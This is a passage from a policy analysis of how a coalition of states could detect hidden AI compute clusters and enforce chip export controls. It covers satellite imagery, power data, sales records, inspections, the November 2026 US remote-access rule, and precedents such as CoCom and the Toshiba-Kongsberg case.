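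In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten tried to work out how small a cluster each method could find, which Wasil and colleagues had not done. For satellites, their answer depends on cooling. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents gives off about 10 MW of heat, which normally takes rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, but the chips fit in about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, against 3 percent of smaller ones, so heavy cooling equipment beside a modest building would look unusual in satellite images. At 1,000 chips, the site can use air-cooled units of the kind found on hospitals and supermarkets. At 100 chips, everything fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

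The best test of this so far used software that Joshua Clymer built to recognise data centres in images. It found every data centre above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four below that size, though four is a very small number. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their threshold of 10,000 chips rests on this single public analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

Teague and colleagues studied whether a state could hide a large cluster on the seabed. They found that outsiders would have the best chance of detecting it during construction or repair, because that work requires specialised shipyards and cable-laying vessels. They think a state would more likely build underground or disguise the site as ordinary industry. Scher and Thiergart caution that observers who see signs of underground digging may not be able to tell a data centre from any other tunnel.

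Electricity use gives a second, independent signal. AI chips run around the clock, so their load is high and flat, while most commercial buildings use much less power at night. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 MW, so a flat load of 10 MW narrows the search but one of 1 MW hardly does. The grid data usually come from the target's own utilities, and a government that generates power on site can keep the load off the grid.

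Investigators can look for hidden chips in sales records because, according to Scher and colleagues, even a classified programme will probably have bought its chips through traceable channels at some point. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, add the records of firms that supply data centres with other specialised parts. Investigators can use such records to set an upper limit on how many chips a state might be hiding. Epoch AI could not trace 4.5 million frontier chips to a named company. Koopmanschap and Barten assume that investigators could trace many of these, which would leave around a million unaccounted for worldwide. That limit is high, since a million chips would fill a thousand clusters of 1,000.

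For a single small country, though, sales records may be the coalition's best evidence. A state without a chip industry can have no more chips than it imported, so the records mainly miss smuggled chips. The method is much weaker for China because foreign sales records don't cover domestic production. Outsiders can estimate a known factory's output from its floor area or its number of lithography machines, but the estimate could easily be wrong by thousands of chips.

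Informants may reveal violations that technical monitoring misses. Teague and colleagues note that when Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. A large run therefore needs technicians as well as engineers, and any of them might disclose it. Wasil and colleagues suggest rewards modelled on the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties collected as a result of their information. The programme paid $83 million in total to three people who reported Merrill Lynch's misuse of customer funds.

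Intelligence agencies could also watch researchers. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest looking for those whose habits change as though they had joined a secret project. Barnett notes that few people can advance the frontier, so others might notice if several disappeared from public work. Both methods are best suited to detecting a frontier project. Dozens of developers have already completed training runs of 10^24 FLOP, so a small, unremarkable team could probably manage one.

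Intercepting communications is of limited help because most of a training run's traffic passes between chips inside the building, and an operator can suppress the little that leaves it. Sensors that pick up vibration or electromagnetic emissions have to be close to the site, so a coalition could use them to confirm a suspicion about a particular site but not to search a whole country.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can find most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if nobody is hiding them, but that the chances fall sharply below this size. They do not rule out that a government could hide a site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although hiding one near the top of that range would be difficult. So d may be low for a strict cap, even when several detection methods are combined. It is higher for a frontier project, which would have to avoid detection through satellite images,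 sales records and its own staff.

### What needs access or special hardware

Finding a data centre doesn't show outsiders what it is computing, because the same chips can train a model, run an existing one or forecast the weather. For this reason, *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report led from Oxford, concludes that unilateral methods alone cannot verify compliance with rules on AI development. These methods mainly catch false or missing declarations, so they are most useful against a government that has made declarations.

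Inspectors who get inside can do much more. They can match each chip's serial number to a declared inventory, look for hidden rooms and interview the staff. The New START treaty allowed the United States and Russia up to 18 similar inspections each a year, mostly to count weapons. Inspectors could also install instruments. Baker and colleagues think measuring a cluster's power draw may be enough to tell training from everyday use of a finished model, but Harack and colleagues say it is very hard to classify workloads reliably even when nobody is hiding anything.

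They put more hope in a method that would check the computation without exposing its contents. While a cluster runs, trusted hardware produces a cryptographic commitment, a short string of characters that can later be used to verify the data but doesn't reveal them. The operator later sends the actual code and data to a neutral data centre that both sides have built and inspected. Computers there confirm that the data match the commitment, test whether the run obeyed the rules, and release only the result. If the operator submitted a harmless program in place of the real one, it would not match the commitment.

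The commitments could come from security features already built into some leading AI chips, or from new devices attached to the network cables between machines. Harack and colleagues think engineers might design and install the network devices within months, because older factories could make them and both sides could inspect them. Adding new mechanisms to the chips would take years, because redesigned chips would have to replace those in use. They judge that states cannot yet verify rules on data centre computing, but could after about five years of serious effort. Every version of the plan requires the inspected government to cooperate.

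Chips that a coalition sells are a partial exception, because the seller can build in the check. Aarne and Petrie describe chips that prove their approximate location, or that stop working unless someone renews their licence. They point out that a seller could enforce its own export controls with such features, even if the buyer doesn't trust them. But the millions of chips already in use lack these features, and a state that makes its own chips would have no reason to add them.

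Even governments with nothing to hide may refuse access, because opening a site to inspectors can also help a rival target it. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff. Military data centres are the hardest case. Barnett thinks some states may refuse to include them in any count, and everyone else would then have to guess how many chips those centres hold.

### How the detectable size moves

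As algorithms improve, a dangerous project may become small enough to hide. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given result falls each year by a factor of between 3, the MIRI draft's figure, and 60. A hidden site with 1,000 H100s can perform about 1.3 × 10^25 operations in a year. To match a model that takes 5 × 10^26 operations today, it would need algorithms about 40 times more efficient. That would take a little under three and a half years at the threefold rate and about eleven months at the sixtyfold rate. The MIRI draft's limits on research would not bind a state outside the agreement.

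Aarne and Petrie are less worried because better algorithms help large clusters as well as small ones, so states with the most compute should stay ahead and could use their more capable systems to defend against weaker ones. On this view, a coalition only has to control the frontier as it advances. Barnett worries that some abilities are dangerous at a fixed level, whatever anyone else has. If a model could help someone make a pandemic virus, a better model elsewhere might not prevent the harm. Which view is right depends on whether defences keep pace, and nobody has good evidence on that yet.

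Distributed training, in which several sites share one run, makes buildings harder to find. Harack and colleagues assume that it will work with little loss of efficiency, partly because Google has already trained a Gemini model across several data centres. If so, a hundred sites with 1,000 chips each could complete the frontier run in the table in the same 145 days, with no site drawing more than 1.4 MW. Aarne and Petrie doubt that anyone could train a leading model on huge numbers of home computers.

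A state that split the work among a hundred sites would still need 100,000 chips, along with more technicians than a single site requires and steady data traffic between locations. Barnett suggests that internet providers could look for this traffic, though he expects that a competent adversary might disguise it. Distributing the training evades the satellites, but sales records and informants could still expose it. A state does not need to distribute a run of 10^24 FLOP, because one small site is enough.

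A developer in the target state can train a model on chips rented in another country, so satellite images of the target's territory would show nothing. The company that owns the chips holds the evidence in its customer records and bills, and the coalition needs help from the government that regulates that company. A customer could also split a training run into many small jobs. To catch this, Harack and colleagues propose checking a random sample of small jobs. If inspectors examined 1 percent of all jobs, they would almost certainly pick at least one from a run split into 1,000, although they would still have to recognise it as part of something larger. Rented compute may be easier to police than a hidden cluster if the host country cooperates, but if it doesn't, the coalition has two governments to persuade.

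### Proving that nothing is hidden

A government can prove that it has a data centre by letting inspectors in, but it has no comparable way to prove that it has no others. Aarne and Petrie think a census of chips could cover most of the world's stock, because a few large companies own so much of it. But they doubt that anyone could conclusively rule out a secret government site, since a government can order its companies to falsify their records. A coalition would therefore have to decide how much doubt to accept.

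In 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests but could not agree on inspections. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) recounts the dispute as a warning for AI. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so Washington wanted to inspect suspicious sites. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the Americans asked for seven. Each number reflected a government's judgement of how much uncertainty it would accept, rather than a technical calculation, and Moscow also weighed the opportunities inspectors would have to spy. The two sides disagreed about procedures and wording as well, and the talks failed. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the only kind that required inspectors on the ground.

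The number of inspections mattered, but so did the number of suspect sites, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a country has 5,000 buildings of the right size and power use, and one of them hides a forbidden cluster. A detection method that wrongly flags only 1 percent of innocent buildings would still leave about 50 suspects. Three random inspections of those suspects would have a 6 percent chance of finding the cluster, and seven would have a 14 percent chance. If other intelligence cut the list to ten, the chances would rise to 30 and 70 percent, so better intelligence would help the coalition more here than four extra inspections.

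False alarms also affect the target's decision. If the coalition punishes on suspicion, it may punish a government that complied, which raises w in the earlier formula. A more sensitive search can raise both d and w, so it makes the threat more effective only if d × f rises by more than w.

Daley argues that AI makes this bargaining harder because solving one problem tends to worsen another. Better software for analysing images and power data would detect more violations, but it would also let the inspecting side infer more secrets from the same data, so the inspected side would want to share less. The remaining gaps would then give domestic opponents of the deal a reason to demand more access. He is writing about two rivals who each want some warning of what the other is doing. A state that rejects the rules altogether offers no inspections, so the coalition has to rely on what it can detect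 by its own methods.

A coalition could copy the 1963 treaty and ban only what outsiders can check. A site of 10,000 H100s, close to the smallest that satellites can reliably detect, can perform about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP in a year. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would set the ban at 10^27 FLOP, which such a site would need about eight years to reach. The coalition could hold an uncooperative state to that limit with fair confidence, at least until algorithms or concealment improve. But the ban would permit runs a thousand times larger than the MIRI draft allows, and anyone who thinks the stricter limit is necessary for safety will think this defeats the rule's purpose.

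### Evidence that would persuade allies

A state that detects a violation usually needs others to join in the penalty. Its own knowledge of the violation affects d in the formula, and the evidence it can show its partners affects f, the chance of follow-through. An American agency might be sure that a cluster exists and still fail to persuade the Dutch or South Korean government to give up trade over it.

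Governments often keep their best evidence to themselves, because showing it can expose the source, as the CIA feared in the Libyan case. Harack and colleagues cite work by the political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson on this "disclosure dilemma". Scher and colleagues suggest relying on electricity data where possible, because they are less sensitive and easier to share. Commercial satellite images have the same advantage. But these kinds of evidence prove the least. They can show that a building uses a lot of power, but evidence that someone inside is training a forbidden model would probably have to come from an informant or an intercepted message. Allies would have to take that evidence on trust.

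Photographs of the Kalahari test site in 1977 were persuasive because a nuclear test site in a desert has few innocent explanations. Photographs of a warehouse full of computers would be less persuasive because it could have many innocent uses. The mistaken case for invading Iraq in 2003 also gives allies a good reason to ask for more than another government's assurance.

The type of rule changes what the coalition has to prove. An investigator can prove an export control violation by producing a serial number, a shipping document and a chip in the wrong country. The coalition needs evidence of the computation itself to show that a state exceeded a compute cap. The MIRI draft makes any undeclared cluster above sixteen H100-equivalents a violation. A rule like this falls between the other two, since the coalition has to convince partners only that the chips are there.

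A coalition could go further and treat a refusal to admit inspectors as the violation, so that it wouldn't have to prove what the state was hiding. Intelligence agencies already pass suspicions about undeclared nuclear sites to the International Atomic Energy Agency, and Aarne and Petrie expect something similar for AI chips. An agency's tip could lead to a request for access, and the state could be penalized if it refused. But this would also punish states that refuse in order to protect military secrets. Harack and colleagues attribute part of Saddam Hussein's obstruction of inspectors to his fear that they might learn how his security services protected him.

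Partners would also have to act quickly. Under Daley's model agreement, members decide in advance what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences are. An enforcing coalition could do the same among its own members without the target's signature. Otherwise, the allies will start debating the evidence only after it arrives, and if they take a month to agree, a run on 1,000 chips will already have finished.

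## Chip export controls and the countries whose help they need

US export controls on AI chips, which began in October 2022, show how much a coalition depends on other countries even when it only withholds goods. The US government can forbid Nvidia to ship a chip to Shanghai, but it has less control over whether a Malaysian data centre rents the same chip to a company from Shanghai, or whether the Dutch company ASML sells a lithography machine to a Chinese plant.

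The United States' main instrument abroad is the foreign direct product rule. Under this rule, it claims control over a good made entirely in another country if the maker used certain American technology or equipment. Nearly every advanced AI chip qualifies, because the plants that make them use American tools. The claim still applies when the chip is resold and, as the National Law Review (2026) explains, even after a foreign manufacturer builds it into a server. A company that ignores the claim risks a fine or a place on the Entity List, the US government's trade blacklist.

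The United States does sometimes penalise an ally's firms for breaking its export controls. In June 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs those controls, settled with the German company Robert Bosch. According to BIS (2026), Bosch had shipped about $72 million of foreign-made sensors and car software to the Chinese company Huawei without a licence, and it agreed to pay $36 million. Enforcement was slow, as the settlement came almost six years after the first shipments in September 2020. The penalty was half the value of the goods, and it fell on the company and required nothing of the German government.

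### Smuggled chips and rented chips

*BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), a legal commentary in National Law Review, describes three ways a Chinese company that could not buy the best AI chips could get computing power before November 2026. It could have the chips diverted through a third country, which was illegal. It could design its own chip and have a foreign factory make it. Or it could rent time on chips in someone else's data centre, which looked legal. In October 2023, BIS had barred exports of the chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but it had not made clear whether this covered chips that a Chinese company only rented.

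Southeast Asia became the centre of the rental business. The chip analyst Dylan Patel said on the ChinaTalk podcast's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, recorded in January 2025, that Malaysia had been adding around three gigawatts of data centre capacity within a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. He attributed much of the demand to ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and to other Chinese companies. Mondaq's *Post-Recission* recounts a report that a Chinese company's engineers carried 80 terabytes of training data to Malaysia by hand, to train models on American chips there and take the results home.

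The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has the best available estimate of China's rented compute. In October 2026 it estimated that remote access to foreign data centres would provide about 24 percent of China's computing capacity by the end of the year and 31 percent by the end of 2027, according to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*, which cites Deutsche Welle. About three-quarters of the rented capacity was in Southeast Asia, so the region would supply nearly a fifth of all Chinese AI compute. The estimate is rough because data centres don't publish their customers' nationalities, and the 2027 projection predates the new US rule.

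Smuggling is even harder to measure. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Prosecutors see only a small part of the trade. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced guilty pleas from a Texas company and its owner in a case involving at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips. That is roughly 5,000 chips at the price Scher and colleagues use, about $31,000 for an H100. The government has also reportedly hidden trackers in some shipments.

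The largest suspected case of chip diversion is still an allegation against Megaspeed, a Singapore company with data centres in Malaysia. US officials suspect it of helping to divert chips to China, which it denies. Megaspeed spent over $4.8 billion on Nvidia chips within two years, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). If the chips cost about as much as H100s, it bought about 150,000 of them, more than the frontier training run in the last section would need. Press reports from late October 2026 also alleged ties between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former Megaspeed executive. Huang resigned on 12 November. Whether Megaspeed moved any chips across a border or only rented them out matters a great deal legally, but it makes little difference to a Chinese developer that wants to train a model.

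Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, said on social media that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese firms had developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow into China. The claim rests on one person's research. Even if he is right, the companies may have rented the chips abroad without smuggling anything.

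### How the November 2026 rule works

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule in force since 19 November, is an attempt to close all three routes. The part about renting applies to data centres anywhere outside the United States. It concerns customers with headquarters, or a parent company's headquarters, in Macau or in one of the countries under a US arms embargo, a group that includes China, Russia and Iran. The rule works through the companies that sell and own the chips:

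1. Before shipping, the seller finds out whether the data centre gives such customers access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", or will do so.
2. The seller obtains the data centre's own customer checks, including who owns or controls each customer.
3. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knew of a forbidden use, unless the seller resolves the doubt first.
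4. Above the threshold, the seller needs a licence, and BIS decides each application case by case.
5. If a data centre starts serving such customers above the threshold later, it needs a licence itself, even if it had no part in importing the chips.

Total processing performance, or TPP, is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so 758 of them exceed the threshold. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* calculates that 334 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, or five of the racks in which Nvidia sells them, would also exceed it. On the last section's assumptions, 758 H100s could finish a training run at the MIRI draft's limit in just over five weeks, but would need about half a century for a frontier run. A Chinese customer that stays under the threshold can therefore still train models that a strict cap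 would forbid.

A Chinese company might try to rent 700 chips from each of a hundred operators and combine them. BIS counts "linked data centers" together, meaning sites that pool their resources over a network, and a single training run spread over many sites would probably link them. But each operator sees only its own customer's records, so the violation might be visible only to the Chinese company, or to an agency that could compare records from many countries.

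Commercial recommender systems, such as software that picks the next video or product to show a user, are exempt if the exporter reports them. A data centre operator could claim the exemption and train something else. To reduce this risk, BIS limits the exemption to systems designed and used exclusively for recommendations, but it would still need someone to check how the chips were being used.

The rule's second part concerns diversion. It requires a licence for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is, and the Commerce Secretary can add countries. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt if the supplier sends BIS a monthly report on what it shipped and to whom. This exemption does not apply to the control on rented compute. The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points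 out that an American company's data centre in Malaysia needs a licence if it serves Chinese customers above the threshold.

US export policy toward the United Arab Emirates has been less consistent. In July the United States gave the country A:5 status, a privileged place in the export system that no other Arab state had held, as Ata (2026) reported in *Major US boost for UAE*. This opened the way for its government to obtain AI chips without a licence. In November the new rule imposed a licence requirement on the UAE, with an exception for transactions that involve only preapproved entities, according to *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight. The exception may cover the most important buyers, in which case little has changed in practice. Other governments could still conclude that the United States may curtail a privilege within four months of granting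 it.

The third part deals with chips that Chinese firms design and foreign factories make. In 2024 analysts took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a die made by TSMC, which was not allowed to supply Huawei. Another Chinese design firm had apparently placed the order. BIS now presumes that certain advanced chips are controlled data centre chips, and the November rule removes several of the ways a factory could rebut this. Factories also need a licence to ship such chips for a designer that BIS has neither approved nor authorised. Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for designers in Israel, since companies there can't qualify as authorised. Israel is hardly the target, so this is a small example of how a broad rule can harm a coalition's friends.

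The export rule does not cover compute that a Chinese company rents in a data centre in the United States, because the chips there have not been exported. Washington is asking Malaysia to give up customers that American cloud companies may still serve from the United States.

### Whether the rule would survive a challenge

The law firm WilmerHale doubts that BIS has authority for everything it is trying to do. The agency used to advise companies that providing computing capacity was a service outside its rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user. It then supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give it power over such services. Congress has not passed the bill, and BIS has gone ahead without it.

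BIS has an argument that changing an exported chip's use from a permitted one to a forbidden one counts as a "transfer" within the foreign country, which BIS already has the power to regulate. This fits a data centre that takes on a new Chinese customer. It's less obvious that the same law lets BIS regulate a foreign company's sale of computing time on chips that it owns and doesn't move.

The agency also now says that the 2023 rule always required a licence if a Chinese company remotely used more than half of a data centre's compute, and it advises violators to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls such assertions "significant but contestable". A data centre operator that relied on the earlier advice must now either report conduct it thought was legal or risk being found out. This resembles the problem that Pauly found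 in disarmament, where a target that admits past conduct may be punished for the admission. BIS could have reduced the problem by offering an amnesty for old contracts.

Under the rule, a data centre that already has contracts to provide "significant" compute to Chinese customers has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Nobody can know before then how BIS will treat a refusal. WilmerHale notes that the rule doesn't specify which prohibition these licences would lift. The threat is weakest against an operator that has all the chips it wants, because it can keep renting them out until they wear out, even if it loses its next delivery.

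The rule's origins also raise doubt about whether BIS will enforce it vigorously. BIS (2026) announced that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this unusual wording as a sign that the government was divided over issuing the rule at all. If so, BIS has to carry out penalties under a rule that others had to direct it to issue.

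### What Washington can do to a transit country

BIS has threatened uncooperative governments, as news reports said. Its official text says it will monitor for countries that "tolerate evasion" and consider import restrictions, new licence requirements for advanced chips and a lower status in the US export system. Companies and individuals involved in evasion could also face placement on the Entity List and temporary export bans.

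The threat is broad but vague. BIS promises only to consider these steps, and the rule's summary gives no test for whether a government is tolerating evasion or failing to notice it. Import restrictions would presumably need a different legal basis, since the export control law covers goods leaving the United States. This vagueness lets Washington respond in proportion, but it also makes it hard for a government to know what would satisfy Washington.

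The licence requirement for the five countries contains a clearer bargain. When BIS reviews an application, it considers how effective the country's export controls are and how well the government works with BIS on enforcement. A government that helps can expect more chips fairly soon, so it doesn't need to trust a promise about the distant future. In the terms of the earlier formula, the requirement includes an assurance as well as a threat.

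For Malaysia, G is the substantial income from Chinese tenants. UA.News reports that 16 of the country's 27 new data centres are in Johor, where ByteDance uses capacity, and that Alibaba Cloud has six data centres in Malaysia. But L could include chips for every other customer, so the Malaysian government has good reason to give way as long as the data centres can find other tenants. American cloud companies would be the obvious replacement because they are exempt from the country licence. That makes it easier to comply, but it could also make the rule look like a way to win business for American firms, which would make compliance harder to defend at home.

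Malaysia has gradually moved towards the American position. Since 14 July 2025 it has required a permit for exporting high-performance American AI chips or moving them through the country. The permit addresses smuggling but has no effect on chips that stay in Johor and are used by a customer in Beijing. In November 2026 the trade minister said that data centres would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Records of both are among those that outside investigators most want and find hardest to obtain. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers worth about $390 million that may have contained Nvidia chips.

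None of these steps required Washington to punish a government. They are consistent with the threat working, but both countries also want a reputation as safe places for high-technology investment, and neither has cut off Chinese tenants. The delay in issuing the rule also gave those tenants time. The Tech Portal cites a Reuters report of 12 November that Chinese AI companies were trying to secure capacity at foreign data centres before the rule appeared.

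### The Netherlands and Japan

Supplier countries are harder to pressure than transit countries because the coalition needs their goods. When the United States restricted exports of chipmaking equipment in October 2022, American toolmakers lost Chinese orders while their Dutch and Japanese competitors remained free to sell. The three governments reached an understanding in January 2023 but published no text. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of equipment in July 2023, and the Netherlands began requiring them for its more advanced deep ultraviolet lithography machines in September. The Dutch had kept ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines out of China since 2019.

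Neither government copied the American rules. The Dutch trade minister said before the agreement that her country would not simply accept Washington's terms, and Dutch officials have since insisted on making their own security assessment. Both countries wrote their controls without naming China. They also gave Chinese buyers most of a year to prepare, and the buyers used that time to buy machines, with China accounting for 46 percent of ASML's machine sales in the third quarter of 2023.

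Washington has kept the option of acting without its allies' consent. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended the US claim of jurisdiction to more foreign-made chip equipment but exempted listed countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, in effect rewarding them for having their own controls.

The proposed MATCH Act would give allies 150 days to match American rules on chipmaking machines, after which the United States would apply its own rules to the machines their companies make. The case for the bill is that controls with gaps hurt American toolmakers without stopping China, and that three years of polite negotiation have not closed the gaps, above all in the servicing of machines already sold. A deadline would also let allied governments avoid blame by telling Beijing that they had no choice.

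For the Dutch, the bill raises the question of who decides what a Dutch company may sell. China provided more than a third of ASML's revenue in 2024, so a lot of money is at stake. If the Netherlands matches the American rules under threat, it also accepts that Washington can change them again without asking. The 150-day warning is also long enough for Chinese plants to buy machines and spare parts, as they did in 2023.

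The bill was not yet law in mid-November 2026. On 12 November John Moolenaar, chairman of the House committee on China, and the chairmen of the Foreign Affairs and Intelligence committees asked for it to be included in the annual defence policy act, along with the Remote Access Security Act and two other chip bills, according to National Herald's *US tightens AI chip curbs to block China's remote access*. American negotiators can cite the bill even if it has not passed.

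The United States has tried a similar ultimatum before. In June 1982 President Reagan extended his ban on equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline to the foreign subsidiaries of American firms and to European companies that used American designs. Britain, France, West Germany and Italy all objected. The French government ordered companies to honour their contracts, and some shipped the equipment. Washington blacklisted several firms, then dropped the policy in November. The allies had refused together, and punishing them all would have done more harm than blocking the pipeline was worth.

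Washington has more leverage over ASML than it had over the turbine makers in 1982. The light source in ASML's most advanced machines comes from its subsidiary in San Diego, and ASML could not quickly replace it. But if the United States cut off the part, TSMC and Intel would also stop receiving new machines. The threat could work if the Dutch believed that Washington would accept that loss or find a partial measure that avoided it. A compromise somewhat stricter than the present Dutch rules is more likely.

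### What CoCom achieved

The closest precedent for a standing coalition is the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, which ran from 1949 to 1994 and had 17 members by the end. The members met in Paris, agreed unanimously on lists of restricted goods, and each enforced the lists under its own laws. CoCom had no treaty and no common penalty for members that cheated. Under a 1951 law, the US threatened to end aid to countries that sold forbidden goods, but presidents granted exceptions and never cut the aid. The members stayed together mostly because they feared the same enemy, and they still argued constantly about the lists.

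The Toshiba-Kongsberg case shows how enforcement worked in practice. Between 1982 and 1984 the Japanese company Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union large computer-controlled milling machines that could shape quieter submarine propellers. The Norwegian state company Kongsberg supplied the control units. Toshiba Machine had told the Japanese government that the machines were a simpler type. CoCom learned of the sale only when an employee of a trading company involved in it wrote to its Paris office at the end of 1985, and Japanese officials at first accepted Toshiba Machine's denials. The United States used its own intelligence to press the Japanese and Norwegian governments, and the affair became public in 1987.

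Japan and Norway then acted quickly. Japan prosecuted two executives and increased the penalties in its export law, and Toshiba's chairman and president resigned. The US Senate still voted to ban all Toshiba products, but American companies that relied on Toshiba's parts lobbied against the ban. The law passed in 1988 barred imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading arm for three years, while Toshiba itself was barred only from selling to the US government for the same period.

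A tough response improved an ally's enforcement, so the case partly supports the American approach today. But the Soviet Union kept the machines, and the coalition needed an informant to find out about them. The punishment shrank once American buyers realised what it would cost them. Megaspeed's $4.8 billion in purchases raises a similar difficulty, because Nvidia is the supplier with the most to lose from a thorough investigation and had lobbied against the remote access rule.

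AI has no equivalent of CoCom, the Cold War export control committee. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced CoCom in 1996, also works by consensus, but Russia is a member and can block decisions. In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, a declaration by friendly countries about securing the AI supply chain from minerals to finished chips. It states shared aims but has no binding control lists or penalties. Singapore was among the first to sign, and eleven months later it was on the list of five countries that need licences. The evidence may justify listing Singapore, but doing so weakens the idea that joining an American coalition protects a country from American controls.

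### Reversals and retaliation

A target deciding whether to resist will look at what happened to earlier American measures. Several did not last.

| US measure | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, January 2025 | The Commerce Department said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and repealed it in November 2026 |
| Licence requirement for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for China, April 2025 | The government agreed to allow sales again that summer |
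| Affiliates Rule, extending the Entity List to subsidiaries, September 2025 | BIS suspended it in November 2025 and has kept it suspended until January 2027 |
| Presumption that BIS would refuse licences for chips like the H200 to China | BIS began to review applications case by case in January 2026 |

The Diffusion Rule, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), was the most ambitious of these controls. It would have sorted the world into tiers and controlled even the weights of some AI models, the numbers that make up a trained system. Companies and allied governments protested, and a new administration dropped the rule before enforcing any of it, which left anyone who had prepared to comply worse off than those who had waited. The memory of this will make the November 2026 rule less credible. The new rule is tighter in one respect, since its threshold for renting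 is less than half the 26.9 million TPP a year that the Diffusion Rule let each customer buy without a licence.

The Federal Register rule on H200 sales to China caps shipments of a product at half of what American customers receive, requires the buyer to screen for unauthorised remote users and demands checks on every shipment before export. These are sensible precautions if one accepts the sale, but they don't undo the effect on allies, whom Washington was asking to forgo Chinese business at the same time. As Bessent acknowledged, Chinese companies have ordered few H200s, so the United States lost credibility by reversing its policy and earned little from it.

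The Affiliates Rule is different because China pressured the United States into suspending it. Under BIS (2025), a company at least half owned by firms on the Entity List would automatically face the same restrictions. This would have closed one of the easiest ways around the list, founding a new subsidiary. Ten days after BIS published the rule, China announced new controls on rare earths, which factories need for magnets, motors and chipmaking equipment. China mines most of the world's supply and refines nearly all of it. The new controls also covered foreign goods that contained small amounts of Chinese material, an idea China had plainly taken from the American foreign direct product rule. Trump and Xi met at the end of October 2025, and each side suspended its measure for a year. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) then prolonged the American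 suspension by two months.

This is the clearest case so far of a target making the coalition back down, and China's earlier retaliation made it unsurprising. China restricted gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, in the summer of 2023, as the Dutch and Japanese controls took effect. It banned their sale to the United States in December 2024, a day after Washington announced another round of chip rules. The retaliation grew with each round until it was painful enough to change American policy.

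China can do the same to a supplier country, with fewer risks. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands, because it feared the owner was moving technology and production out of Europe. Within days, China stopped exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant. The chips were cheap and simple, but European carmakers warned that they would soon have to halt production, and in November the Dutch suspended the order. A Dutch minister considering a request for tighter lithography controls will remember this. If Washington wants allies to take such risks, it probably has to offer them something in return, such as shared stocks of minerals or a promise to respond together.

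Some American threats have held. The extreme ultraviolet machines have stayed out of China through three presidencies, and the Bosch settlement and the November rule both came under an administration that was also selling chips to Beijing. Congress often favors a different policy from the White House, as the four bills in November show. A target can reasonably expect American policy to be inconsistent, but not necessarily weak. The most likely mistake is to assume that the present rule will last, whether it is strict or lenient.

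### What denial has achieved by 2026

Chip export controls have made AI development harder for China. Of the frontier chips that Epoch AI could trace or attribute, only about 1.1 million are Chinese. If the Institute for Progress is right, Chinese firms rent almost a quarter of their compute from foreign providers, and Washington can now try to cut off that access. Without extreme ultraviolet machines, Chinese factories must print fine circuits in repeated passes on older equipment, which costs more and ruins more chips. They are also short of high-bandwidth memory.

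Denying China chips has not kept it away from the frontier of AI. Business Standard describes Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, as a major step towards closing the gap between openly available models and the best proprietary ones. DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about three times the compute at which the MIRI draft's ban would begin, using some 2,000 chips that Nvidia had designed to satisfy the export rules of the time and sold legally. So even the controls of the past four years, aimed at a single country by the state with the most leverage, did not prevent the kind of training run that a strict compute cap would forbid. Those controls were meant to preserve an American lead, not to prevent such runs.

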